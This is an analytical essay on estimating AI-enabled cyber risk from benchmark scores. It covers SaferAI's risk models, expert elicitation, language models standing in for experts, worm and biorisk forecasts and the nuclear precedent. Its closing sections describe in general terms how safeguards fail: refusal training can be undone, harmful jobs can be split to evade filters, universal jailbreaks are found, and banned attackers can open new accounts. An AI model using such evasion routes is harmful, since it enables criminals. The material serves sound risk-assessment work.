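In late 2025, scores on both benchmarks still had room to rise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 55% of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran, and the highest BountyBench score SaferAI knew of for finding flaws was 12.5%. Cybench scores almost certainly have little room left to rise now. This is a serious limitation because the risk model gives the same risk estimate for every AI model that solves all the tasks, however much they differ in ability.

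Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although phishing and ransom negotiation are stages in several of the scenarios, so the experts have to guess how well an AI model negotiates from how well it hacks. SWE-bench was not among the 24 benchmarks. Its tests score answers objectively and its tasks have difficulty ratings, but those tasks resemble a real attack even less than the tasks in the other two benchmarks do.

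### How the score enters

The experts see a benchmark task rather than a percentage. For each risk factor, they estimate what the value would be if attackers had an AI model and this were the hardest task it could solve, meaning that it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. They assume that the model can also do all the easier tasks and will usually fail at harder ones. SaferAI encourages them to think about what else such a model could probably do.

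The experts repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and SaferAI interpolates between the five resulting points to draw a curve. The small-firm scenario has ten factors to estimate, so each expert makes 50 judgements. Each judgement includes a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence in that range. Nine human experts did this for the small-firm scenario, and a language model playing five invented experts supplied the numbers for the other eight scenarios.

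To use the curve, someone has to convert a percentage score into the hardest task the AI can solve. SaferAI's list ranks 42 Cybench tasks by difficulty, two more than in the original paper, so a score of 60% corresponds to about the first 25. The hardest of these for which the human experts gave estimates is Partial Tenacity, in 24th place. A score of 60% would therefore enter the risk model as "can solve everything up to Partial Tenacity".

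AI models don't solve tasks in the order that people find them difficult, so a risk model can be far off when it assumes that a system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it. On BountyBench, the best system at the time found the flaws that SaferAI had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. SaferAI added these ranks to get 113, noted that the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. This credits the system with twelve tasks it had failed and ignores three much harder ones it had solved.

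### A worked example

In the final step, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the ranges that expert gave, and multiplies the values to get an expected annual loss. It repeats this many times. Because each draw uses only one expert's ranges, the results include the view of someone who expects AI to help at every stage.

The following example shows only the arithmetic, without the uncertainty, and all its numbers are invented. Like the published risk models, it assumes that every criminal can use the AI model freely.

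| Quantity | No help from AI | AI model at the threshold score | Where a real figure would come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 75 | Baseline from records, increase from judgement |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 4 | Baseline from records, any increase from judgement |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% | Baseline from records, increase from judgement |
| Successes per year | 10 | 24 | Multiplication |
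| Share of successes that cost over $500 million | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | Judgement, with very few records |
| Chance of at least one such loss in a year | 0.5% | 1.2% | The formula below |

Suppose that successes happen independently of each other at an average rate of *λ* per year, and that a share *q* of them cost more than $500 million. Then:

$$P(\text{at least one loss over 500 million dollars}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda q}$$

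At baseline, *λq* is 10 ÷ 2,000 = 0.005, which gives a yearly probability of 0.5%. With the AI model, *λq* is 24 ÷ 2,000 = 0.012, which gives 1.2%. This exceeds a 1% tolerance, so the developer would need stronger safeguards or a less capable model.

The developer could also work backwards from the tolerance to a cutoff score. The tolerance allows about 20 successes a year, because 20 ÷ 2,000 is 1%. If the experts' answers implied 16 successes at a score of 40% and 24 at a score of 60%, a straight line between those points would put the cutoff at about 50%.

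The verdict depends heavily on the uplift, the part based on expert judgement. If the experts had said 65 groups and 7% instead of 75 groups and 8%, the estimate would be about 18 successes a year and a 0.9% chance of a loss over $500 million, and the same AI model would pass. Few people could claim to tell 7% from 8% when judging a hypothetical AI model.

The share of very costly attacks matters just as much. If it were 1 in 1,000, the baseline alone would come to just under 1%, and almost any help from AI would push the risk above the tolerance. The developer must also decide whether the tolerance covers all damage or only the damage that AI adds. In this example AI adds 0.7 percentage points, which would be acceptable if the tolerance covers only added damage.

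### Expected loss and the chance of a very bad year

The example so far doesn't give an expected annual loss, because that depends on how much each success costs. Suppose an ordinary success costs $1 million on average, and the 1 in 2,000 successes that cause more than $500 million in damage cost $2 billion each. The average success then costs about $2 million, and the expected annual loss rises from $20 million at baseline to $48 million with the AI model.

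Suppose the rare attacks are half as common but twice as costly. The expected loss with the AI model is still $48 million, but the chance of a loss over $500 million falls to 0.6%, which is within the tolerance. The expected loss can be high even when the tolerance is met, as in the earlier example of a 0.9% chance of losing $50 billion. An insurer setting a premium would care mostly about expected loss, while a regulator worried about a shock that companies couldn't absorb would care more about the exceedance probability.

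Markov's inequality puts a ceiling on the exceedance probability: the chance that losses reach $500 million is at most the expected loss divided by $500 million. An expected loss of $48 million gives a ceiling of 9.6%, which is too high to show whether the true probability is below 1%. A developer that knew only the expected loss would have to keep it below $5 million to be sure of meeting the 1% tolerance, and in this example ordinary crime already costs four times that.

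SaferAI's nine published risk models give expected annual loss, but a tolerance like the one in the Cybench rule is an exceedance probability. This makes it hard to use the models' results with such a tolerance. Murray and colleagues mention that decision-makers may prefer an exceedance probability, but they don't calculate one.

The simulation produces a range of dollar figures with probabilities attached, but that range shows how unsure the experts are about damage in the *average* year, not how much damage varies from year to year. In the example, the experts might all put the expected loss somewhere between $20 million and $150 million. No draw in the simulation would then come near $500 million, and a reader might wrongly conclude that such a loss was impossible, when its actual chance was about 1% a year. Murray and colleagues say their method can support claims about the probability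 that annual damage exceeds a given amount, but as published, it supports claims about the probability that *expected* damage exceeds that amount.

The fix is to run one simulation inside another. SaferAI lists this extension but left it out to keep the method simple. The outer simulation would draw the uncertain averages, as it does now. For each draw, the inner one would simulate many possible years, with a random number of successful attacks and a random cost for each. The share of simulated years with losses above $500 million would be the exceedance probability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar practice in banks, which model the frequency and the size of losses from fraud and internal failures separately. Banks have their own loss records for this, but for cyberattacks someone would first have to estimate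 how the cost per attack is distributed, because SaferAI asked its experts only about the average.

### Rare losses, partial successes and linked factors

Even the average is hard to estimate when a few attacks cause much of the damage. In the example, half of the expected loss comes from 1 attack in 2,000. Someone who studied 500 past attacks would have a 78% chance of finding none of the very costly ones. If they found none, they would estimate the average cost at about $1 million, half the true figure. Experts who rely on the cases they know will tend to make the same mistake. SaferAI accepts that its method probably understates risk when losses are distributed this way, and recommends modelling the extreme cases separately.

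The risk model also simplifies each stage to pass or fail. Real attackers often succeed only partly. They may encrypt half of a company's machines, or get in but leave traces that help the company catch them later. The model counts an attack that fails at the last stage as doing no damage, even though the victim may spend weeks cleaning up. Attackers also repeat some stages many times, for example when they spread from one machine to the next, and the experts have to give a single probability that covers all those attempts.

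The risk models also leave out routes to harm that nobody thought of. Modellers in other industries often add a small allowance for these, but SaferAI set it to zero for simplicity, which lowers the estimates.

The factors can also affect each other. If AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, crime becomes more profitable and more people will probably take it up, but the published risk models ignore this link. Its effect can be large enough to matter. Suppose that with AI there are either 50 or 100 groups, and either 4% or 12% of attempts succeed, with each value equally likely. If the two factors are unrelated, the expected number of successes is 24, as before. If the 12% rate always occurs with 100 groups and the 4% rate with 50, the expected number is 28.

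Attacks are also linked to each other. The formula in the worked example treats each success as a separate event, but one flaw in widely used software can expose hundreds of companies at once. If a single flaw led to 600 successful attacks costing $1 million each, the year's losses would total $600 million, but the formula would miss them because it counts only single losses above $500 million. Touzet and colleagues give a similar warning about FAIR, a method companies use to express cyber risk in dollars. Its users often assume that factors are independent and that extreme losses are very rare, and both assumptions can make large losses look less likely than they are.

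### The nuclear precedent

SaferAI presents its method as a first step toward estimating risk the way nuclear power came to do it. The model is the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which US nuclear regulators published in 1975. It was the first large study to trace how combinations of equipment failures and human errors could lead to a reactor accident, and to estimate the probability of one. It estimated the chance that a reactor's core would melt at roughly 1 in 20,000 per year.

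Critics objected most to the study's executive summary, which made reactor accidents look about as dangerous to the public as meteorites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in 1978 that the general approach was sound but that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its numbers. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

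Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck and its operators made a series of mistakes. Traditional safety analysis focused on a few severe accidents, such as the sudden break of a large pipe, and was poor at predicting chains of small failures like this one. The 1975 study, by contrast, had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk. As Touzet and colleagues recount, the accident did much to establish the new approach.

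The study correctly identified where the danger lay, but its absolute probabilities remained in dispute. If the same is true for AI, people will be able to use risk models to find the stages of an attack where AI helps most well before they can trust the models' dollar figures. Murray and colleagues seem to agree, since they advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers and suggest relative comparisons instead. But a cutoff such as 60% depends on the absolute number.

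Progress may also be slower than in nuclear power. Engineers can test a valve thousands of times to learn how often it sticks, whereas criminals adapt, and both they and their victims often keep attacks secret. In addition to probability estimates, nuclear regulators require proof that a plant would survive certain severe accidents, however unlikely. The US Navy doesn't accept probability estimates when it certifies that a submarine is safe from flooding, because nobody can verify them. Touzet and colleagues would like AI regulation to combine probabilities with firm guarantees, but they concede that developers don't understand their models well enough to provide such guarantees.

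Because cyberattacks happen every day, cyber risk models can be checked sooner than models of rare events. A forecast that crime will multiply can fail within a year or two, while a forecast about reactor meltdowns can take decades to check. For example, one of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts a large rise in attacks per group once AI models can solve all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect this rise to be visible in security companies' data. They add that it would be hard to attribute the rise to any particular level of AI ability, because AI models keep improving while the crime figures change.

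## What experts estimate when they are shown benchmark results

Nobody has records of how often criminals succeed with an AI model that scores 60% on Cybench, so risk modellers ask specialists to estimate it. *Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for collecting such estimates and how uncertain each expert is about them. SaferAI uses a version in which experts answer separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their answers. The organisers don't press the experts to agree, and combine the final answers mathematically. Few people have taken part so far, and they have disagreed a lot about what a benchmark score means.

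### One step of one attack

SaferAI first asked experts to estimate risk from benchmark results for one step of one cyberattack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a criminal group that sends targeted phishing emails to an S&P 500 company, installs malware on its systems, and then steals from it or demands a ransom. The experts estimated only the chance that the group would succeed in developing and deploying the malware, assuming that the phishing had already worked and that the group could use the AI model without restrictions. Professional forecasters in another study had put this chance at 25% if the group had no AI.

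The experts read descriptions of five Cybench tasks. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if that were the hardest task its AI model could solve. They worked in two panels and had 15 minutes per task, including five minutes of discussion. The table shows the averages of their final answers, which Murray and colleagues print in full.

| Hardest task the AI can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
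|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

The best AI models covered by the pilot could reliably solve tasks that took the fastest human team up to about half an hour. Murray and colleagues conclude that such models raised the attack's chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. If nothing else changed, expected damage would rise by 20% to 40% in the first case and by 60% to 160% in the second.

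These numbers come from very few people. SaferAI invited twenty experts and eleven accepted, but two of those couldn't attend and two more left after an hour. The organisers later dropped two others who had misread the question, which left five answers for each of the three hardest tasks. For Frog WAF, the final answers were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%. The 40–65% range describes uncertainty about the average of these two opposed opinions, and none of the five answers falls inside it.

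Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI model that can solve hard exercises would help them a great deal. Group B argued that the exercises are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware has to deal with many connected problems at once, and that few criminals know how to use an AI model well. More Cybench results wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it is about what the results mean. Murray and colleagues accept this, and recommend tests closer to real attacks instead of more exercises of the same kind.

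The discussions probably made the members of each group seem to agree more than they did. One person in group B began at 75% for the easiest task and lowered their estimate to 30% after five minutes of discussion. Someone in group A went from 40% to 55% on Just Another Pickle Jail. The five answers on the hardest task may therefore give little more information than two independent opinions.

The experts also saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some said they felt pushed to raise their estimate each time. Others asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the task every time or only once. One expert thought Unbreakable was more tedious than creative, despite its two-hour solve time, and gave it a lower estimate than Network Tools.

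### Nine experts on ransomware

For the study of nine attack scenarios, Murray and colleagues gave experts weeks rather than minutes to make their estimates. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists they approached agreed to take part. Each made about 50 estimates for the small-firm ransomware scenario, discussed them in an online workshop led by *superforecasters* (people with very good records in forecasting tournaments), and then gave a second set of estimates. SaferAI did this for only one scenario because it took about eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

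The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Two experts who expect an attack stage to succeed 70% and 90% of the time differ by a factor of 1.3, but two who expect 20 and 200 criminal groups differ by a factor of ten. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed much the same. The risk model multiplies these estimates together, so its result is least certain for the most capable AI models, which are the ones a safety threshold is meant to identify.

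The workshop discussions explain some of the spread. Several experts argued that AI wouldn't remove the main obstacle to growth in the number of criminal groups, because getting into the ransomware business takes more than technical skill. For example, LockBit, a large ransomware operation, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to bypass such requirements by reusing old ransomware code that anyone can download. The counterargument was that victims take a gang's threats seriously only if they recognise its name.

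Ransom negotiation caused some of the sharpest disagreement. Some experts thought an AI model could find more damaging material in the stolen files, or write more persuasively for criminals whose English is poor. Others said that payment depends mostly on company policy, and that police negotiators would be better at negotiating than the AI. Many found it hard to infer anything about negotiation from a hacking exercise. One argument was that AI models that were good at coding used to be good at most other things too, but newer training methods have weakened this link.

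Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts were less sure of themselves when they disagreed with the group. They measured the correlation between the width of each expert's ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group average. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were about as confident when their guesses were far from the average as when they were close to it. This doesn't show who was right, since the whole group could be wrong. Some answers also looked like mistakes. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task.

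The human estimates are also coarse, because SaferAI rounded each AI model's score down to the nearest of the five tasks that the experts had rated. It calculated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model it considered on Cybench, had solved about 48% of the 42 tasks, which corresponds to the 20th task in order of difficulty. The experts had rated no task between the 11th and the 24th, so SaferAI rounded this score down to the 11th, Primary Knowledge, which took the fastest human team 11 minutes. For estimates based on Cybench, a model that scores 27% would therefore get the same human estimate as one that scores 55%.

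### Language models as stand-ins

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make estimates in the roles of five invented cybersecurity experts, and one real expert checked the answers for implausible values. To compare the model's answers with the human ones, SaferAI also had it estimate the small-firm scenario.

The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. However, SaferAI gave both the same baseline values, so an estimator can look accurate just by staying close to them. The language model's estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the experts'. Three of the four risk factors are quantities, so if all three were 70% too low, the estimated damage would be about 37 times too low, even with perfect probabilities. In some cases, the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more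 than ten times the language model's.

Nobody knows which estimate is more accurate. Murray and colleagues note that the language model's estimates tend to be close to those of the more conservative human experts, and that its estimates of total risk may be systematically too low. The simulated experts' estimates also varied less than the real experts' did, perhaps because one language model produced all five sets. The simulated experts sometimes estimated that an AI model would help criminals less if it could solve a harder task, although SaferAI had specified that this model could also do all the easier tasks.

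At the level of the best AI models in late 2025, estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it was much higher still for a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The largest increase at the 2025 level was for an amateur who uses phishing to redirect a company's payments. Claude's stated reasons were that AI models can write personalised emails and gather information about their targets. Since neither benchmark tests these skills, the estimate must have come mostly from Claude's prior assumptions about AI.

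In two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state, the estimated risk fell below the baseline. Claude reasoned that current AI tools would slow skilled attackers down and sometimes mislead them. That could happen for a while, but attackers can stop using tools they find unhelpful, so it is a poor reason to expect lasting protection.

The other cause was statistical. The simulation calculates the average of each quantity from its lowest, most likely and highest values:

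$$\text{average} = \frac{\text{lowest} + 4 \times \text{most likely} + \text{highest}}{6}$$

Murray and colleagues found that Claude often narrowed wide, lopsided ranges, which can lower the average even when the most likely value rises. Suppose the baseline for some quantity has a most likely value of 10 and a range of 1 to 100, which gives an average of 23.5. If Claude estimates that AI raises the most likely value to 12, but gives a range of only 8 to 16, the average falls by almost half, to 12.

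The same effect lowered individual risk factors in several scenarios where the total still rose. The "seven out of nine" result therefore partly reflects how wide the baseline ranges were, and is weaker evidence than it seems of where AI helps criminals.

Murray and colleagues warn against using their figures for decisions until someone has validated them, partly because they relied on a language model. They suggest making relative comparisons instead, but these also need care because the narrowing affects some scenarios more than others.

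Language models may still be worth pursuing as estimators, because they are much cheaper than people and will probably get better at forecasting. They only need to match human experts to be useful, but researchers can't establish whether they do by comparing them with nine people whose own accuracy is unknown.

### Worms, and a capability instead of a score

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) told people to assume that AI had a particular dangerous capability and then asked about the damage, which avoided the need to interpret a benchmark.

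A worm is malware that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Halstead and Righetti of GovAI studied worms that encrypt or destroy data. They estimate that in 2017 the two best-known examples, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused damage of about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. Both used attack code that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked that April. Halstead and Righetti call such code an *elite exploit*. It works against widely used software, requires no mistake by the user, and lets the attacker run programs on the victim's computer with a high level of control. They think writing such code is by far the hardest part of making a destructive worm.

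Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Thirteen superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts answered in the summer of 2025, though two of the experts completed only a shorter version. Respondents assumed that access to AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers write an elite exploit with three months of full-time work, and that anyone could download the AI model, which had no safeguards. They compared this with a baseline in which AI stopped improving. The table gives median answers. The baseline probabilities were calculated from the reported increases.

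| Estimate for 2026 | Respondents | No further AI progress | With the assumed capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion | Experts | about 12% | 41% |
| Chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion | Superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Expected damage from all such worms | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

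Experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the chance of a $10 billion attack both roughly tripled, although the experts' probabilities were more than twice as high. The two groups therefore agreed more closely on how much AI would multiply the risk than on the baseline risk.

Both baselines are also far above the 1% tolerance in the fictional Cybench rule, even though they count only losses of at least $10 billion, twenty times the rule's $500 million. A developer who accepted these baselines could apply such a tolerance only to the risk its own model adds.

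The estimates of total damage are harder to believe. Halstead and Righetti count two destructive worms that caused at least $1 billion in damage between 2009 and 2025, and the damage from these averages somewhat under $1 billion a year. The respondents' baselines are at least ten times that, and Halstead and Righetti themselves call these baselines implausible.

Guesses about extreme events could account for much of the excess. The median respondent in each group gave roughly a 0.1% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026, which adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected annual loss. An answer of 0.01% would add a tenth as much, and few people can distinguish between those two probabilities by intuition.

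Halstead and Righetti also estimated the damage from its parts. They divided attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the strongest states. For each class *i*, respondents estimated the chance *C* that it could launch a destructive worm within a year, and the chance *W* that at least one of its members would want to. With *D* for the damage, the expected damage from the first major attack is:

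$$\left(1 - \prod_i (1 - C_i W_i)\right) \times D$$

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. If it were 20% and an attack cost $10 billion, the expected damage would be $2 billion. Halstead and Righetti themselves supplied the damage figures, which range from $1 billion to $150 billion. By this method, the assumed capability adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to expected damage. The direct answers about total damage imply an increase of $52 billion for the median expert and $23 billion for the median superforecaster. However, those answers cover every worm attack in the year, and the formula covers only the first.

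With so few respondents, one person changing their answer could noticeably move the medians. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. Respondents had no chance to discuss their answers, and only four experts took part in a second round that winter.

The respondents did badly on one question that events have since partly tested, which was when AI would reach the assumed capability. Their median forecasts ranged from 2029 to 2032. In April 2026, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, which produced working attacks on flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times. Its predecessor had managed this twice in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti now say they can't rule out that a model of this level, freely available and without safeguards, would already meet their definition. Forecasting AI progress several years too late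 doesn't make the respondents wrong about the damage that would follow, but it does give less reason for confidence in their estimates.

Nobody will be able to score the damage forecasts themselves. The baseline forecasts assumed that AI would stop improving, which it didn't, and the alternative ones assumed that a study at the end of 2025 would find a capability that models didn't yet have.

### Forecasts about biology and AI in general

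Experts on biological risk have come closer to converting a test result directly into a yearly probability. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the baseline chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives 2028 as the year for these estimates.

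Respondents didn't have to break the risk into stages, so the survey is much simpler than SaferAI's method. But it doesn't show why they thought the risk would increase fivefold, or what would happen at a slightly lower score. The forecasters again underestimated AI progress. They expected the capabilities in the survey around 2030 or later, but some had apparently already arrived when the institute published the results.

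GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* instead combines estimates of separate factors. It assumes that AI lets an additional 10% of people with science degrees make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report estimates that this adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed it gave similar median estimates. The two methods give increases of similar size, which is mildly encouraging, but they cover different events and assume different capabilities.

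Broader forecasts from 2026 include economic damage but don't depend on any test result. In May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed experts and superforecasters on the chance, by the end of 2050, of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. If the risk were the same every year, these would be about 4% and 5% a year. An event could qualify on deaths alone, though, and 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than $100 billion in damage.

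*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists about AI risks over a five-year period. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that they gave a 12% chance that AI-enabled weapons and similar capabilities for mass harm would lead to more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2030. That estimate assumed reasonable efforts to reduce the risk, and it rose above 20% without them. The sample is much larger than in the cyber studies, but it includes specialists in ethics and policy as well as technical researchers, and only about a fifth of those with trackable invitations completed the survey. A developer couldn't use these forecasts to set a benchmark threshold, because they don't include an estimate of how the risk would differ for a model with a lower score.

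### Asking for the parts or for the total

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher who co-wrote the framework by Campos and colleagues, doubts that splitting an attack into steps improves the estimate. In a 2026 online exchange with Jakub Kryś of SaferAI, he suggested showing cybersecurity experts everything known about a new AI model and asking them directly how much damage it would do in a year. He thinks people can learn little from benchmark scores about the likely effects of a model such as Claude Mythos.

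Roger's main argument is that a fixed formula leaves out effects such as profitable attacks attracting more criminals. If companies start losing a lot of money, they will spend more on defence, and a government might intervene. AI could also make new kinds of attack possible, or help companies find their own flaws first. An expert estimating total damage can take all of this into account, if only roughly. SaferAI's risk models mostly can't, because they assume that the factors are independent and that defences don't change. Roger would still collect narrow estimates, but he would give them to the people who judge the total, and he wants those people to explain their reasoning.

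Kryś replied that experts in SaferAI's workshops found narrow questions easier to think about and agree on. When people estimate total damage, each may imagine a different attacker, target and level of defence, so it is hard to tell whether they disagree about the risk or interpreted the question differently. Splitting the risk into parts also shows where it comes from, which helps a developer decide what to protect first. He cited a standard elicitation textbook, which refers to three studies from 1988 to 1996 in which detailed questions led to better estimates. He admitted that the studies are old and may not apply to this kind of model, and that errors in combining the parts could cancel out the benefit.

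Roger disputed that easier agreement is an advantage. If experts agree about every part but would disagree about the total, they must disagree about how to combine the parts. SaferAI chose how to combine them itself, so the published range wouldn't include this disagreement.

Roger has the stronger argument here, and SaferAI's own studies support him. The pilot covered only one step of one attack, and the experts still split into two camps and asked what defences they should assume. In the ransomware study, experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of criminal groups, where the effects Roger describes are strongest. In the worm survey, the groups' totals were usually within a factor of ten of each other, but the groups disagreed considerably about which attackers were dangerous. Some of the agreement on totals arose because every total used the same damage figures.

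But the worm survey also shows how Roger's approach can go wrong. When Halstead and Righetti asked directly about total damage, they got baselines they couldn't believe. Asking for the chance of a $10 billion attack produced more sensible answers. People who want direct estimates would probably do better to ask for the chance that damage exceeds some amount than for an average that depends on tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

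Halstead and Righetti cite evidence that splitting a question can improve estimates, but also that simple models often do as well as complicated ones when data are scarce. Their own risk model covers capability and willingness for each class of attacker, whereas SaferAI asked its experts to estimate ten separate factors for a single ransomware scenario. A reasonable middle course is to collect estimates of the totals as well as the separate factors, and use the totals to correct the detailed models. Kryś would like SaferAI to do this, but says it hasn't had the time or the money to pay the experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which Kryś and Murray co-wrote, lists elicitation and validation among the field's unsolved problems.

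A fair test would divide experts at random into two groups and give both the same description of an AI model and the same crime records. One group would forecast the outcomes directly. The other would estimate the parts of each forecast, and the organisers would combine them. Each outcome would have to be something that somebody counts within a year or so, such as the number of victims ransomware gangs name on their websites. A single yearly total would prove very little, so the organisers would need dozens of outcomes, perhaps separated by country, industry and type of attack.

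Organisers could test the link with benchmarks by asking each expert for several forecasts, one for each range of scores that the best available AI model might reach by a certain date. They would then score only the forecast for the range the model actually reached. This wouldn't measure uplift, because nobody can observe the same year without AI. To measure uplift, researchers would have to compare attackers with and without AI help on individual stages of an attack, in a practice network, and check the experts' estimates against the results. If the estimates for the stages were good but the combined totals were bad, Roger would be right that the difficulty lies in combining them.

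Asking the same people for both the parts and the total, then checking whether their answers are consistent, would be much cheaper. The worm survey came close, but it didn't ask respondents for the damage per attack. Researchers could also try out the full comparison on language models first. A model whose training data ends in a particular month contains no information about later events, so researchers could have it forecast the following year's attacks by both methods, hundreds of times, and check the forecasts immediately.

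## What the estimates assume about safeguards, defenders and scale of use

SaferAI's nine cyber risk models assume that attackers can use an AI model's full capabilities. Murray and colleagues reason that a criminal can get around the safeguards on a closed model, which runs only on servers its developer controls, or download an open model and modify it. They suggest including the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access as a factor in the formula. They left it out because determined attackers could still jailbreak the best models, but they expect it to matter more as safeguards improve.

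### Adding access to the worked example

The access factor should apply only to the attacks that AI adds. If it multiplied the whole loss, perfect safeguards would seem to abolish crimes that people were committing before AI existed. In the worked example, criminals succeed 10 times a year without AI and 24 times with it, so AI adds 14 successes. Write *a* for the share of these that still happen despite the safeguards:

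$$\text{successes per year} = 10 + 14a$$

A 1% tolerance allows about 20.1 successes a year, so *a* can be at most 0.72, which means the safeguards must block at least about 28% of the added attacks.

That answer depends on the guess that AI raises the number of criminal groups from 50 to 75. If AI raised the number to 150 instead, with the same 8% chance of success per attempt, there would be 48 successes a year and a 2.4% chance of a loss over $500 million. The safeguards would then have to block about 73% of the added attacks, even though the AI model and its benchmark score had not changed.

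| Criminal groups with AI | Successes per year without safeguards | Yearly chance of a loss over $500 million | Share of added attacks that safeguards must block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 24 | 1.2% | 28% |
| 100 | 32 | 1.6% | 54% |
| 150 | 48 | 2.4% | 73% |
| 300 | 96 | 4.7% | 88% |
| 750 | 240 | 11.3% | 96% |

The tolerance allows about ten added successful attacks in every row, so doubling the number of added attacks halves the share that can safely get through. Campos and colleagues say that a score and a risk tolerance determine the weakest acceptable control. Here, that control ranges from 28% to 96% for the same score and tolerance, so their rule also needs to include the scale of use.

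A single value of *a* also doesn't show that safeguards can fail for everyone at once, as when one person finds a jailbreak and posts it online. Suppose there are 150 groups, with an 80% chance that the safeguards keep all of them out for the whole year and a 20% chance that a public jailbreak lets all of them in. The yearly risk averages about 0.9%, which meets the tolerance, but in a year when the jailbreak is public it is 2.4%. Fixing the jailbreak within a month would lower that year's risk to about 0.7%, so the speed of the fix can matter as much as the strength of the original safeguard.

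### How well safeguards keep attackers out

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists the main safeguards and their weaknesses. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but this training changes a model's behaviour without removing the underlying ability, and people can undo it. Filters check requests and answers, but their effectiveness is limited in cybersecurity because a criminal and a company testing its own network may ask for the same thing, and criminals can disguise a large harmful job as several small harmless ones. Monitoring an account over time can reveal a pattern that no single request would, although human review is slow. Forged credentials and dishonest insiders can undermine identity checks.

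The UK government's AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak, one that bypasses safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it has tested. But finding one is taking experts longer for some models and some kinds of request. Computer Weekly reports that the time needed rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. Protection still varies between companies, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

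None of these results is a value for *a*. A jailbreak that requires hours of expert time is a much bigger obstacle for some attackers than for others. Several hours of skilled work might stop an amateur who wants to alter the bank details on an invoice. It would hardly slow a ransomware group that attacks 200 companies a year, since the group could reuse the same jailbreak every time. A developer would therefore need a separate access factor for each scenario. Researchers could measure each factor by recruiting people with the skills of that kind of attacker and counting how many got useful help from the protected model.

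Monitoring is also hard to represent as an access factor, because it usually works after an attacker has gained access to the model. In the version with 150 groups, suppose the developer detects and bans each group after one AI-assisted attack, when it would otherwise have made four. That blocks 75% of the added attacks, which is just enough. If every banned group opens a new account and attacks once more before the developer notices, only 50% are blocked and the risk rises to about 1.4%.

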